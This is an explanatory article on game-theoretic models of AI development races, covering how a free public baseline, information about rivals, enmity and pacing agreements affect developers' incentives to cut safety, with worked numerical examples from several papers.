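# AI Race Models and the Effect of a Free Public Baseline

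## What a race model is and what a public baseline could change

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical account of developers, either companies or countries, that compete to build a powerful AI system first and could each get there sooner by taking less care. Economists have modeled research races since at least 1979, at first between firms pursuing a new technology, and AI race models borrow a good deal from that work. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) single out one difference between their model and the older ones, which is that the research itself puts every competitor at risk of a shared disaster.

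Most race models include only the racers, with no free chatbot and no downloadable model that a latecomer could start from, though both exist in the actual industry. The public baseline is the level of AI capability that anyone can use free, or at little more than running cost. If everyone has it, leading means being ahead of it. Few race models include a public baseline explicitly, so most arguments about its effect extend a model built without one. Such extensions carry less weight than results derived in the original papers.

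### The parts of a race model

A race model specifies a set of players and what each one decides. In the experiment reported by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people played rival companies and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms set any speed, from a full pause to full speed, at every moment. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets each lab choose what share of its computing power goes to capability research and fixes the share for safety at 5 percent. "Cutting safety" can therefore mean skipping a precaution, as in the first study, or moving faster than safety knowledge can grow, as in the other two.

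The reward for speed is the prize, which is what the winner gains and the others do not. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which exactly one of two countries develops artificial general intelligence (AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks). That country receives a payoff A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting somebody else's invention. Other models use a contest function, a formula that converts the competitors' efforts or arrival dates into each one's chance of winning, so a lead improves the odds without guaranteeing a win. In Gan's formula, every month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor. A lab one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third if all three were tied. The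 55 percent figure is illustrative, because Gan chose the factor to reproduce a racing speed assumed beforehand.

Modellers often write the disaster as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not occurred yet. The players' behaviour depends most on who bears the loss. In the experiment, a company that cuts corners endangers only its own winnings, whereas Gan and Fudenberg and Koh assume that a catastrophe wipes out every firm's future profits, whoever caused it. Under that assumption, a lab that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds and ignores the rest, which economists call the hazard externality.

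The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own, even if the players dislike the result.

### Two companies and one prize

In the Fernández Domingos and Han experiment, two companies race for at least five rounds, after which chance decides when the race stops. It lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, a company chooses either Safe development, which moves it one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moves it one and a half. The company further ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied companies split them. Each round, a Safe company also earns 1 point if its rival is Safe and 0.6 if its rival is Unsafe, while an Unsafe company earns 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one. A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned, with a probability that grows with the share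 of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, up to a maximum that the experimenters set.

Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 30 percent and each company must pick one way of working for the whole race. The actual experiment used maxima of 10, 60 and 90 percent and let people switch every round. Two Safe companies collect 59 points each, nine from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. A lone Unsafe company collects 121.6 but keeps it only seven times in ten, so it averages 85.1. Two Unsafe companies collect 68 each if they avoid a setback, and average 47.6 once that risk is counted. These totals are calculated from the published rules.

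| Average points (A, B) | Company B always Safe | Company B always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A always Safe** | 59, 59 | 5.4, 85.1 |
| **Company A always Unsafe** | 85.1, 5.4 | 47.6, 47.6 |

Look at it from A's side. If B is Safe, going Unsafe raises A's average from 59 to 85.1. If B is Unsafe, it raises A's average from 5.4 to 47.6. Unsafe is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both cut safety and get 47.6 when both could have had 59. That is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, and neither company can get out of it alone, because going back to Safe would cost it 42.2 points. Game theorists call the pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues describe the same trap for two countries, such as the United States and China, that choose between a "baseline" and an "accelerated" strategy. (Their "baseline" is the slower and more careful way of developing AI,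 and has nothing to do with a public baseline.)

The companies face a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is between about 13 and 51 percent. Below that range, two Unsafe companies do better than two Safe ones, so being Unsafe is in their own interest. Above it, a company earns less by being Unsafe alone than by staying Safe alongside its rival. Mutual safety is then an equilibrium, though mutual recklessness remains one too. The companies then only need to trust each other to stay Safe, which is easier than resisting an incentive to be Unsafe whatever the rival does.

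### Two kinds of public baseline

A baseline for use lets people use a system and nothing more. For example, anyone can ask questions of the free version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, but the model stays on computers that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI can change or withdraw it.

A baseline for building is one that rivals can also develop further. It may consist of research findings or published weights, which are a model's trained parameters. A model whose developer publishes its weights is called an open-weight model. The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied such a baseline in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 under the permissive MIT license, along with six smaller versions (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

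A model can move from the first form to the other, provided the hosted version is cheap enough to count as public. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. For eleven days outsiders could use K3 only through a hosted service, where a provider can monitor customers and cut them off. After that they could modify it, including its safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. Few outsiders had the means to do this, though. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, so even a free download can be a baseline for building for some organisations but not for a small hospital.

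The baseline is the capability of the best freely available system. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached, released or not. The leading developer therefore has one lead over the next developer and another over the baseline, and the two can differ greatly. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that, on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. That figure doesn't account for closed models that had not yet been released.

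### What a baseline could change

The most obvious thing a public baseline could change is the size of the prize. A company can charge a customer only for what its model does beyond the free one. If a model is worth 30 dollars a month to a customer who could get 20 dollars' worth of help from the free one, the company can charge at most 10. A better baseline therefore reduces what a company can earn from a given model, but it may not reduce what the company gains by improving that model. If the improved model were worth 40 dollars to the same customer, the company could still charge 10 dollars more.

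A baseline may also make losing less harmful, because the loser still has what everybody has. This would amount to a higher B in the model of Abraham and colleagues, though that is an interpretation of the model and not one of its results. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses the word "enmity" for how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). A free chatbot probably does little to reduce enmity when a team fears a hostile government's military advantage.

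The worked example shows why it matters which of the two a baseline changes. If the prize shrinks from 100 points to 20 and the risk stays at 30 percent, Unsafe is still the better choice whatever the rival does, because it also earns more points in every round. If the prize stays at 100 but a company that loses outright gets 45 points, staying Safe against an Unsafe rival brings 50.4 points and going Unsafe brings 47.6, so the company stays Safe. Against a Safe rival it would still go Unsafe. The two companies can then settle into an arrangement in which only one of them cuts safety. Both variations are extensions of the game that Fernández Domingos and Han designed, which has no public baseline.

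A baseline for building also changes the competitors' positions, because developers behind the leader can start from it and narrow the lead. In *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026), teams decide whether to publish their models. Publishing brings a team some progress from outside contributors but also gives some progress to every rival, and each team's payoff is its own position minus that of its best competitor. Teams far behind have the most reason to publish, assuming their releases teach the leaders little. If that is right, the teams that are losing have the strongest incentive to raise the baseline. A narrower lead can be dangerous, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes less care the closer its nearest rival is.

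A free public baseline could raise or lower the number of labs in the race. Free weights save a newcomer much of the cost of entering, but a smaller prize may deter it. Gan finds that each added lab makes every lab race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

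How long a lead lasts is separate from how large it is. A lead is shorter when good free models arrive soon after each advance, and longer when firms keep their advances secret. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm sees its rival's internal capabilities only after a fixed lag. When the lag is longer, a firm that abandons a slow pace can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so that pace is harder to sustain. A public baseline would probably not help much with this, because outsiders cannot build on work they have not seen.

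Finally, a baseline can change who bears the risk. Gan analyzes an ideal case where every lab publishes its capability findings at once. All labs then share a single frontier, no lab can get ahead, and each bears all the hazard that its own research adds, so the hazard externality disappears. Real releases come later and leave out private research. They also create another risk, since misuse of a published model can harm people outside the race. Because of this risk, Commey counts the fact that copies can't be recalled as a drawback of open release.

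These effects can work against each other. A single release of weights can reduce the prize, which ought to calm the race, and at the same time bring the laggards almost level with the leader, which may make the leader less careful.

### Three views of the effect

One view is that a public baseline weakens the race, because less is at stake in winning or losing when everybody already has a capable system. Another is that it makes the race closer and riskier, because developers who are behind can build on the free models, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. A third is that the race moves to the frontier, where developers keep competing for capabilities the free systems don't yet have.

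To choose between these views, one has to judge whether smaller stakes outweigh a smaller lead, which depends mostly on the model and the numbers put into it. It also depends on how quickly the baseline follows the frontier. The leader has little left to sell if the free model trails by a few weeks, but keeps most of the prize if it trails by two years. How leaders will respond is hardest to predict. As the baseline rises, a leader could slow down, publish less, or spend more to restore its lead, and a company that depends on revenue may not respond as a government would.

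## A one-shot race: cutting safety to be first

The claim that a leader takes less care when a rival is close behind comes from a model simple enough to solve by hand. Armstrong and colleagues published it in 2013 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. They assume that the first advanced AI will be so powerful that every team wants to finish first, even if it has to skimp on precautions. Each team decides once how careful to be, and those choices settle the race. Several later models relax one of these assumptions. For example, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck play a part in who wins.

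### The set-up

Each of n teams has a capability c, which stands for the talent, money and other resources that would let it build AI quickly if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random and independent, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI.

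The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity.

The number μ sets how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. At μ = 0.5, safety can change a team's score by twice as much as capability can, so a team with no capability that skips every precaution beats the most capable possible team if that team sets its safety above 0.5. At μ = 5, skipping every precaution can make up for a capability gap of at most a fifth of the full range.

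Take two teams with μ = 0.5 and e = 1, so that each team regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster. If both took full precautions, each would win half the time and always succeed, for an average payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowered its safety to 0.8 while the other stayed at 1, it would win 82 percent of the time and average 0.66. The careful team would drop to 0.18 and would have every reason to follow. (These figures, and others below that carry no source, are calculated from the published rules and formulas.)

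### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

All the teams then face the same decision. In equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s·e to it, because it gets s by winning and (1 − e)·s by letting an equally careful rival win. The cut therefore gains it ε·s·e/μ. It also has a cost. In the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, its project is now more likely to fail, by ε, which is a loss of ε/n. As long as the gain exceeds the loss, every team keeps cutting. They stop where the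 two are equal:

s = μ / (n·e)

If μ is at least n·e, the formula gives a safety level of 1 or higher, so every team takes full precautions. In the example, the formula gives 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the risk of disaster is 75 percent. Both teams would prefer that everyone took full precautions, but neither can bring that about alone.

### When each team knows only its own strength

A team that knows its own capability c can choose its safety level s based on it. Suppose two teams both follow a rule of the form s = k·c, so that the more capable team takes more care. The more capable team still wins, and a team with capability c wins with probability c/μ.

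What would a small cut in safety buy? It would let the team beat rivals slightly abler than itself. Those rivals are also more careful, which holds their scores down. Each extra unit of capability adds only 1 − k to a rival's score, so a cut of ε overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − k) ahead in capability. The chance that the rival lies in that band is ε/((1 − k)·μ), and overtaking it is again worth s·e. The cost is a slightly riskier project in the c/μ of cases where the team was winning anyway, or ε·c/μ. Setting gain and cost equal, with s = k·c, leaves k·e = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e). The same steps with n teams give

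s = c / (n·e − e + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1.

With e = 1 and two teams, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The winner is the higher of two draws between 0 and 0.5, which averages one third, so its safety averages one sixth and the risk of disaster is 83 percent. In general the winner's capability averages n·μ/(n + 1), and the risk is

1 − n·μ / ((n + 1)(n·e − e + 1))

for as long as μ is below n·e − e + 1. Past that point the ablest teams take full precautions and the risk falls quickly, to (n·e − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)·μⁿ).

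Things get worse when teams know their own capability, because even the strongest team doesn't use that knowledge to be more careful. In the example, a team with the highest possible capability, 0.5, sets its safety at 0.25, the same level every team would choose without knowing its capability. All weaker teams choose less. At other levels of enmity, too, no team takes more care because it knows its own capability.

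### When everyone knows everything: the lead divided by enmity

In the third case all capabilities are public. Call the leader's lead over the second team Δ (delta), and suppose the leader sets its safety at s. To overtake it, the second team has to make up the difference in capability by taking less care, so its own safety must be below s − Δ. Its payoff from overtaking is therefore at most s − Δ. If it stays behind and lets the leader finish, it gets (1 − e)·s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

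s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)·s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader picks the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake it. That level is Δ/e, or full safety if its lead Δ is at least e. The leader can ignore teams further back, because they would have to give up even more safety to overtake it.

Suppose the leader has capability 0.4, the second team has 0.3, and e = 1. The leader then sets its safety at 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.3 instead, the second team could set its own safety at 0.1 and win, with a 10 percent chance of avoiding disaster. It would take that chance because its payoff is zero if the leader wins. With e = 0.5, the leader can set its safety at 0.2. For this to be an equilibrium, the second team must also choose a low safety level, since otherwise the leader could raise its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the second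 team's safety as (1 − e)·Δ/e, which is zero at e = 1.

The gap between two teams averages μ/3 over all possible draws, or one sixth when μ = 0.5, so the risk is again 83 percent. With n teams, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is larger, the formula has an added term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), to correct for leaders that already take full precautions. At e = 1, the private-information and public-information formulas are the same for any number of teams until μ exceeds 1.

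Although the averages are equal, the winner's safety can differ widely in a single race. If two teams have capabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, the winner's safety is 0.225 when capabilities are private and only 0.05 when they are public. If the second team's capability is 0.05 instead, the private figure stays at 0.225 and the public one rises to 0.40. A race is dangerous under private information when the teams are weak and under public information when their capabilities are close.

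*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits, and gives each team's expected payoff. In the example with public information, that payoff is 0.083, a sixth of what each team would get if both chose full safety.

### What raises the risk

The table shows the chance of disaster for six races.

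| Teams | μ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

μ has the largest effect. When it is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so teams gain little by cutting safety and mostly don't. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about μ, since it depends on the technology, but they suggest steering research toward approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

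Less enmity always helps. When nobody knows any capabilities, or everybody knows all of them, halving e doubles the winner's safety, up to the ceiling of 1. When capabilities are private and there are two teams, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 raises safety by only a third, which is why public information is less dangerous than private information in the second row. Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity can arise because the rivals are already hostile or because the technology is so powerful that losing even to a friendly competitor is harmful. The United States accepted risks in building the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume it would have accepted fewer if the other program had been British.

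Adding teams makes the race more dangerous both when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when every team knows every team's capability. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so each additional team brings the runner-up closer to the leader on average.

With private information, adding teams can lower the risk. Only a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. In the last two rows, going from two teams to five cuts the private-information risk from 3 percent to 1 percent, while the public-information risk more than doubles. But at e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, and by then the two-team risk is already down to about 5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues still prefer merging groups to splitting them up, and they point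 out that split teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

Their most surprising result is that ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in this model, and with high enmity each further piece of knowledge tends to add risk. They treat this as an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from true information. The result is relevant to open releases, which show rivals roughly where the maker stands, though no paper in this section models a public baseline. Of their results, this one depends most on the model's assumptions.

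### When the stronger team can lose

In the 2013 model the highest score wins for certain. If two scores are nearly level, a tiny cut in safety decides everything, which is an extreme reward for recklessness. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the rule with a contest function for a race between two states. With k for a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

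where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If one state is 0.2 ahead on k, it wins half the time at m = 0, 73 percent of the time at m = 5 and 88 percent at m = 10. As m grows without limit the stronger side always wins, and the 2013 formulas for the leader's and the laggard's safety come back.

Risk generally rises with m, the decisiveness of the race, because few states will cut safety if doing so hardly changes their odds of winning. The paper proves this for the no-information and private-information cases. For public information, it proves only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided by luck, and in its simulations risk declines slightly once m is above about 20.

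Whether states are better off knowing each other's strength now depends on m as well. Disclosure leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate a race with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, and find that public information is safer than private when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. As m falls, luck matters more and evenly matched states gain less from a last cut in safety, so states that know they are close quickly become more careful. A state that can't see its rival's strength and fears it is behind responds more slowly. At the same settings, the 2013 formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49 percent with either public or private information. In this example, openness therefore adds danger only in races that are fairly decisive but not perfectly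 so.

This considerably weakens the 2013 warning about information, because nobody knows how large m is for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a field, when researchers are still looking for something that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. They cite estimates from 1939–1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, which ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could accurately forecast its remaining development time, and it then spent heavily to finish faster. If more computing power predictably produces better AI models, the AI race is probably more like the bomb project in 1942 than in 1939, though this is an inference from their account and they don't measure m for AI.

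They also offer historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet leadership exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up rapidly, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. To illustrate the opposite danger, when capabilities are public and close, they use the space race after the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. These cases illustrate the model but are weak evidence for it, because one was picked for each combination of gap and secrecy, and a satellite launch did not expose both countries to a common disaster as the model requires.

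### Other simplifications

In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, which doesn't fit a technology that several developers test along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too, with a weight of up to one half. Teams then tend to take less care, since part of the benefit of their precautions goes to a rival that wins. Weak teams can be an exception when capabilities are private and enmity is below 1, because their own precautions now matter to them even if they lose, but the overall risk of disaster still rises. In the no-information example above, with a certain winner and equal weights, safety falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and the risk of disaster rises from 75 to 87.5 percent. So the original model probably understates the danger on this point.

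The choice of safety is also unrealistically smooth, because teams can set s anywhere between 0 and 1 and each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about two states competing for superintelligence, allows only two policies: pause, which is fully safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. As in the 2013 model, both states race when they are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe much, and both are careful when they fear it enough. The preprint's model also has two other outcomes. In one, both states prefer a joint pause but each will race if it expects the other to. In the other, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

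These outcomes probably come from the all-or-nothing choice, which makes it possible for each state's best policy to depend on what it expects of the other. Roussel and colleagues credit them partly to letting catastrophe be worse than defeat, but that can't be the whole explanation, because disaster is already worse than defeat in the 2013 model whenever the enmity e is below 1. If a safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, rescaling the payoffs gives e = W/(1 + C). For example, winner-takes-all stakes (W = 1) and a catastrophe three times as bad as winning is good (C = 3) give e = 0.25.

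The model's most consequential simplification is that each team moves only once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the 2013 game as static, so questions of observing rivals and coordinating over time do not arise. A team can't speed up when a competitor appears or grow more cautious as its own system becomes more dangerous. It also can't slow down on condition that its rival does the same, which several heads of AI companies say they would want. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach the equilibrium by gradually cutting safety in response to one another, but the mathematics does not include those steps. The abstract of their journal version presents the results as a guide to safer development if they persist in more realistic models, a condition missing from the 2013 abstract.

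## Races over time: evolving strategies and the choice to slow down

In some models, the race unfolds over time, so developers can copy competitors that are doing well or stay slow for as long as a rival does.

### Companies that copy whoever is doing well

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race as a series of W development steps. Two companies compete at a time. A safe company pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company avoids this cost and moves at speed s > 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. (In the 2013 model, s was a safety level.) Each round, the companies divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a much larger prize B, and if they finish together, they split B.

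An unsafe company may suffer a setback, with probability p_r if it was unsafe throughout. In each round, others may also detect its unsafe work with a fixed probability, and it then earns nothing for that round. Fernández Domingos and Han tested a game with a similar setback risk on people, and frontier language models played that game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

Han and colleagues allow three strategies. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means it starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move.

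The companies don't work out their best choice. They imitate. A company compares its own earnings, f_A, with those of another company, f_B, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where β sets how strongly earnings guide the choice. At β = 0 the company flips a coin, and at a high β it almost always copies the better earner. Now and then a company also tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time a population of 100 companies spends in each strategy. For two strategies in a large population there is a shortcut: imitation favours whichever one earns more when the population is split evenly between them.

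### Short races

Han and colleagues call a race short when the prize per step, B/W, is far larger than the benefit b. In their main example the prize is 10,000 and the race has 100 steps, so the prize is worth 100 per step while b is only 4. It's then reasonable to ignore b and c, and the average earnings per round are:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe company** | B/2W | 0 |
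| **Unsafe company** | (1 − p_r)·sB/W | (1 − p_r)·sB/2W |

Everyone earns more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r)·sB/2W, which simplifies to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Safety spreads by imitation when the top row of the table adds up to more than the bottom row, that is, when B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r)·3sB/2W, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and also earns the companies most. Above 78 percent, the same is true of safe development. In between, companies drift into unsafe development although they would all earn more if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that a regulator should enforce safety there in a short race. They argue that making companies change their behavior outside that zone would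 lower welfare.

At a risk of 60 percent, two safe companies earn 50 each per round and two unsafe companies earn 30 each, but an unsafe company facing a safe one earns 60 and leaves its rival with nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. At 70 percent, an unsafe company would earn only 45 against a safe rival, so companies that could trust each other would stay safe. Companies that imitate more successful ones still end up unsafe, because in an evenly split population safe companies get nothing from half of their races and average 25, while unsafe ones average about 34.

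The 33 percent threshold depends on counting earnings per round. Two unsafe companies split the same prize as two safe ones but get it sooner, and in the model a prize won in two thirds of the time is worth one and a half times as much. If only the total counted, two unsafe companies would do worse than two safe ones at any level of risk, apart from the saving on c. The claim that everyone gains from recklessness when the risk is low therefore holds only if the prize is worth more when it arrives early. Welfare in this model is the companies' average earnings and excludes harm to the public.

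Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race. An unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round, and a company that copies it from the second round on never catches up. More competitors make matters worse, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, and that team wins. With five teams, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent, while the lower one stays the same.

Han and colleagues also model disasters that destroy some or all of the safe rival's earnings. This doesn't change the thresholds in short races, because a safe company that has lost to an unsafe one has hardly any earnings to lose.

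Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let safe companies respond to an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it or refusing to cooperate with it, though this also slows the safe company. If the punishment is severe enough to stop the rival altogether, safety spreads throughout the dilemma zone, even when punishing slows the safe company just as much. Punishment can also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited everyone, a drawback that rewards for safe rivals don't have.

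### Long races

A race is long when the prize is so distant that the benefit in each round matters more. Suppose there are a million steps, the prize is still 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and nobody detects unsafe work. Two safe companies earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each as long as they avoid a setback. If the risk of a setback is below 50 percent, both companies therefore do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe.

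Conditional safety now works because the first round no longer decides the outcome. It can displace always-unsafe development when the risk is above 25 percent, while always-safe development can do so only above 64 percent. So when the risk is between 25 and 50 percent, companies can end up more careful than is good for their earnings. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

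That conclusion is weak because their formula assumes that a conditionally safe company runs no risk of disaster when it takes unsafe steps in response to an unsafe rival. If it ran the same risk as the rival, conditional safety would spread only above 50 percent, and the range in which companies are too careful would disappear.

### Unequal networks

In all of these results, any company may compete with any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers on networks, where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. On a regular grid, almost nothing changes. On a network with a few very well-connected hubs, unsafe development becomes much rarer in the dilemma zone of a short race, although it doesn't vanish. Hubs tend toward safety in short races, and making the best-connected developers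 permanently safe leads others to become safe too. In a long race, one permanently safe developer in a thousand is usually enough to make the whole population safe if it is at the largest hub, even where risk-taking would earn more. Hubs have this influence because they take part in more races and so earn more in total. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of links, the results are nearly the same as without a network. These findings may apply to an industry of many small firms, but they probably have little bearing on a handful of leading labs that all compete with one another.

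### Two firms that can watch each other and slow down

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* look ahead, unlike companies that imitate. In the paper, Fudenberg and Koh examine pacing, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for in September 2026. Pacing means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether profit-seeking firms would ever do this without a government forcing them.

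The firms' speeds range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can cope with, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, the shared disaster can happen at any moment. A firm's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

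Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.4 a year, g is 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any height above the threshold. Profits grow 20 percent a year if both firms race and 10 percent if both pace along the threshold. Racing together therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth, which is worth the danger to the firms only if the hazard is below 10 percent a year. In general, this lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β).

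If a leading firm's rival will race whatever happens, slowing to the threshold pace cuts the leader's own contribution to growth from 60 to 30 points, while the rival still takes away 40. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 30 percent a year. The general formula for this cutoff is (1 − g)α. It differs from the previous one by (1 − g)β, the part of the gain from racing that comes at the rival's expense.

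Fudenberg and Koh prove that the cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

- **Racing only (hazard below 10 percent in the example).** A firm that starts level with its rival at the threshold and races alone earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever the rival does. Since that is more than pacing would bring, a promise to pace forever can't hold.
- **Both possible (10 to 30 percent).** Both firms would be better off pacing. Each will pace if it expects the other to, but racing is also an equilibrium, because slowing down against a committed racer only gives away the lead.
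- **Pacing only (above 30 percent).** Universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In the middle region, a small difference in payoffs can decide whether the leader races or slows down. Fudenberg and Koh calculate one case in which a slightly advanced firm, at the threshold, leads a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and then races again. It therefore keeps racing for a gain of about 1.5 percent, but would slow down if it expected the rival to pace after catching up.

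The threat of a race can keep firms slow. Provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms tied at the threshold can keep pacing indefinitely if and only if, at every later point, they prefer pacing together to racing together. Both firms pace, but if either breaks away, both race forever. This threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium. Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains a possible equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

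"Pacing only" is less reassuring than it seems, because much depends on where the firms start. With the numbers above, a hazard of 20 percent and a discount rate of 25 percent a year, two tied firms that are already above the threshold will pause if safety research can catch up within about two years. If it needs longer, they give up waiting and race on. That two-year limit corresponds to about one year of full-speed progress beyond what is safe. An agreement to pace would therefore be much easier to keep if the firms made it before they were far past that point.

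### Why a hidden lead makes pacing harder

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability at every moment. With Fudenberg and Koh's fixed lag, a new model is invisible to the rival for a time L, during which it brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can notice. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are moving at maximum speed.

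In the example, a year of secrecy gives the cheating firm a permanent lead of half a year's full-speed progress. Its profits are then 22 percent higher than if the firms were racing with neither ahead. Whether that gain tempts a firm to cheat depends on how much the firms have to lose by racing. The table uses the same numbers as before to calculate the longest lag at which pacing survives, using Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

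| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing can't last at any lag |
| 11% | 4 months |
| 15% | 20 months |
| 20% | 44 months |
| 30% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. At 11 percent, a few months of hidden work are enough to break the arrangement. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators working inside the company, because this would shorten the lag.

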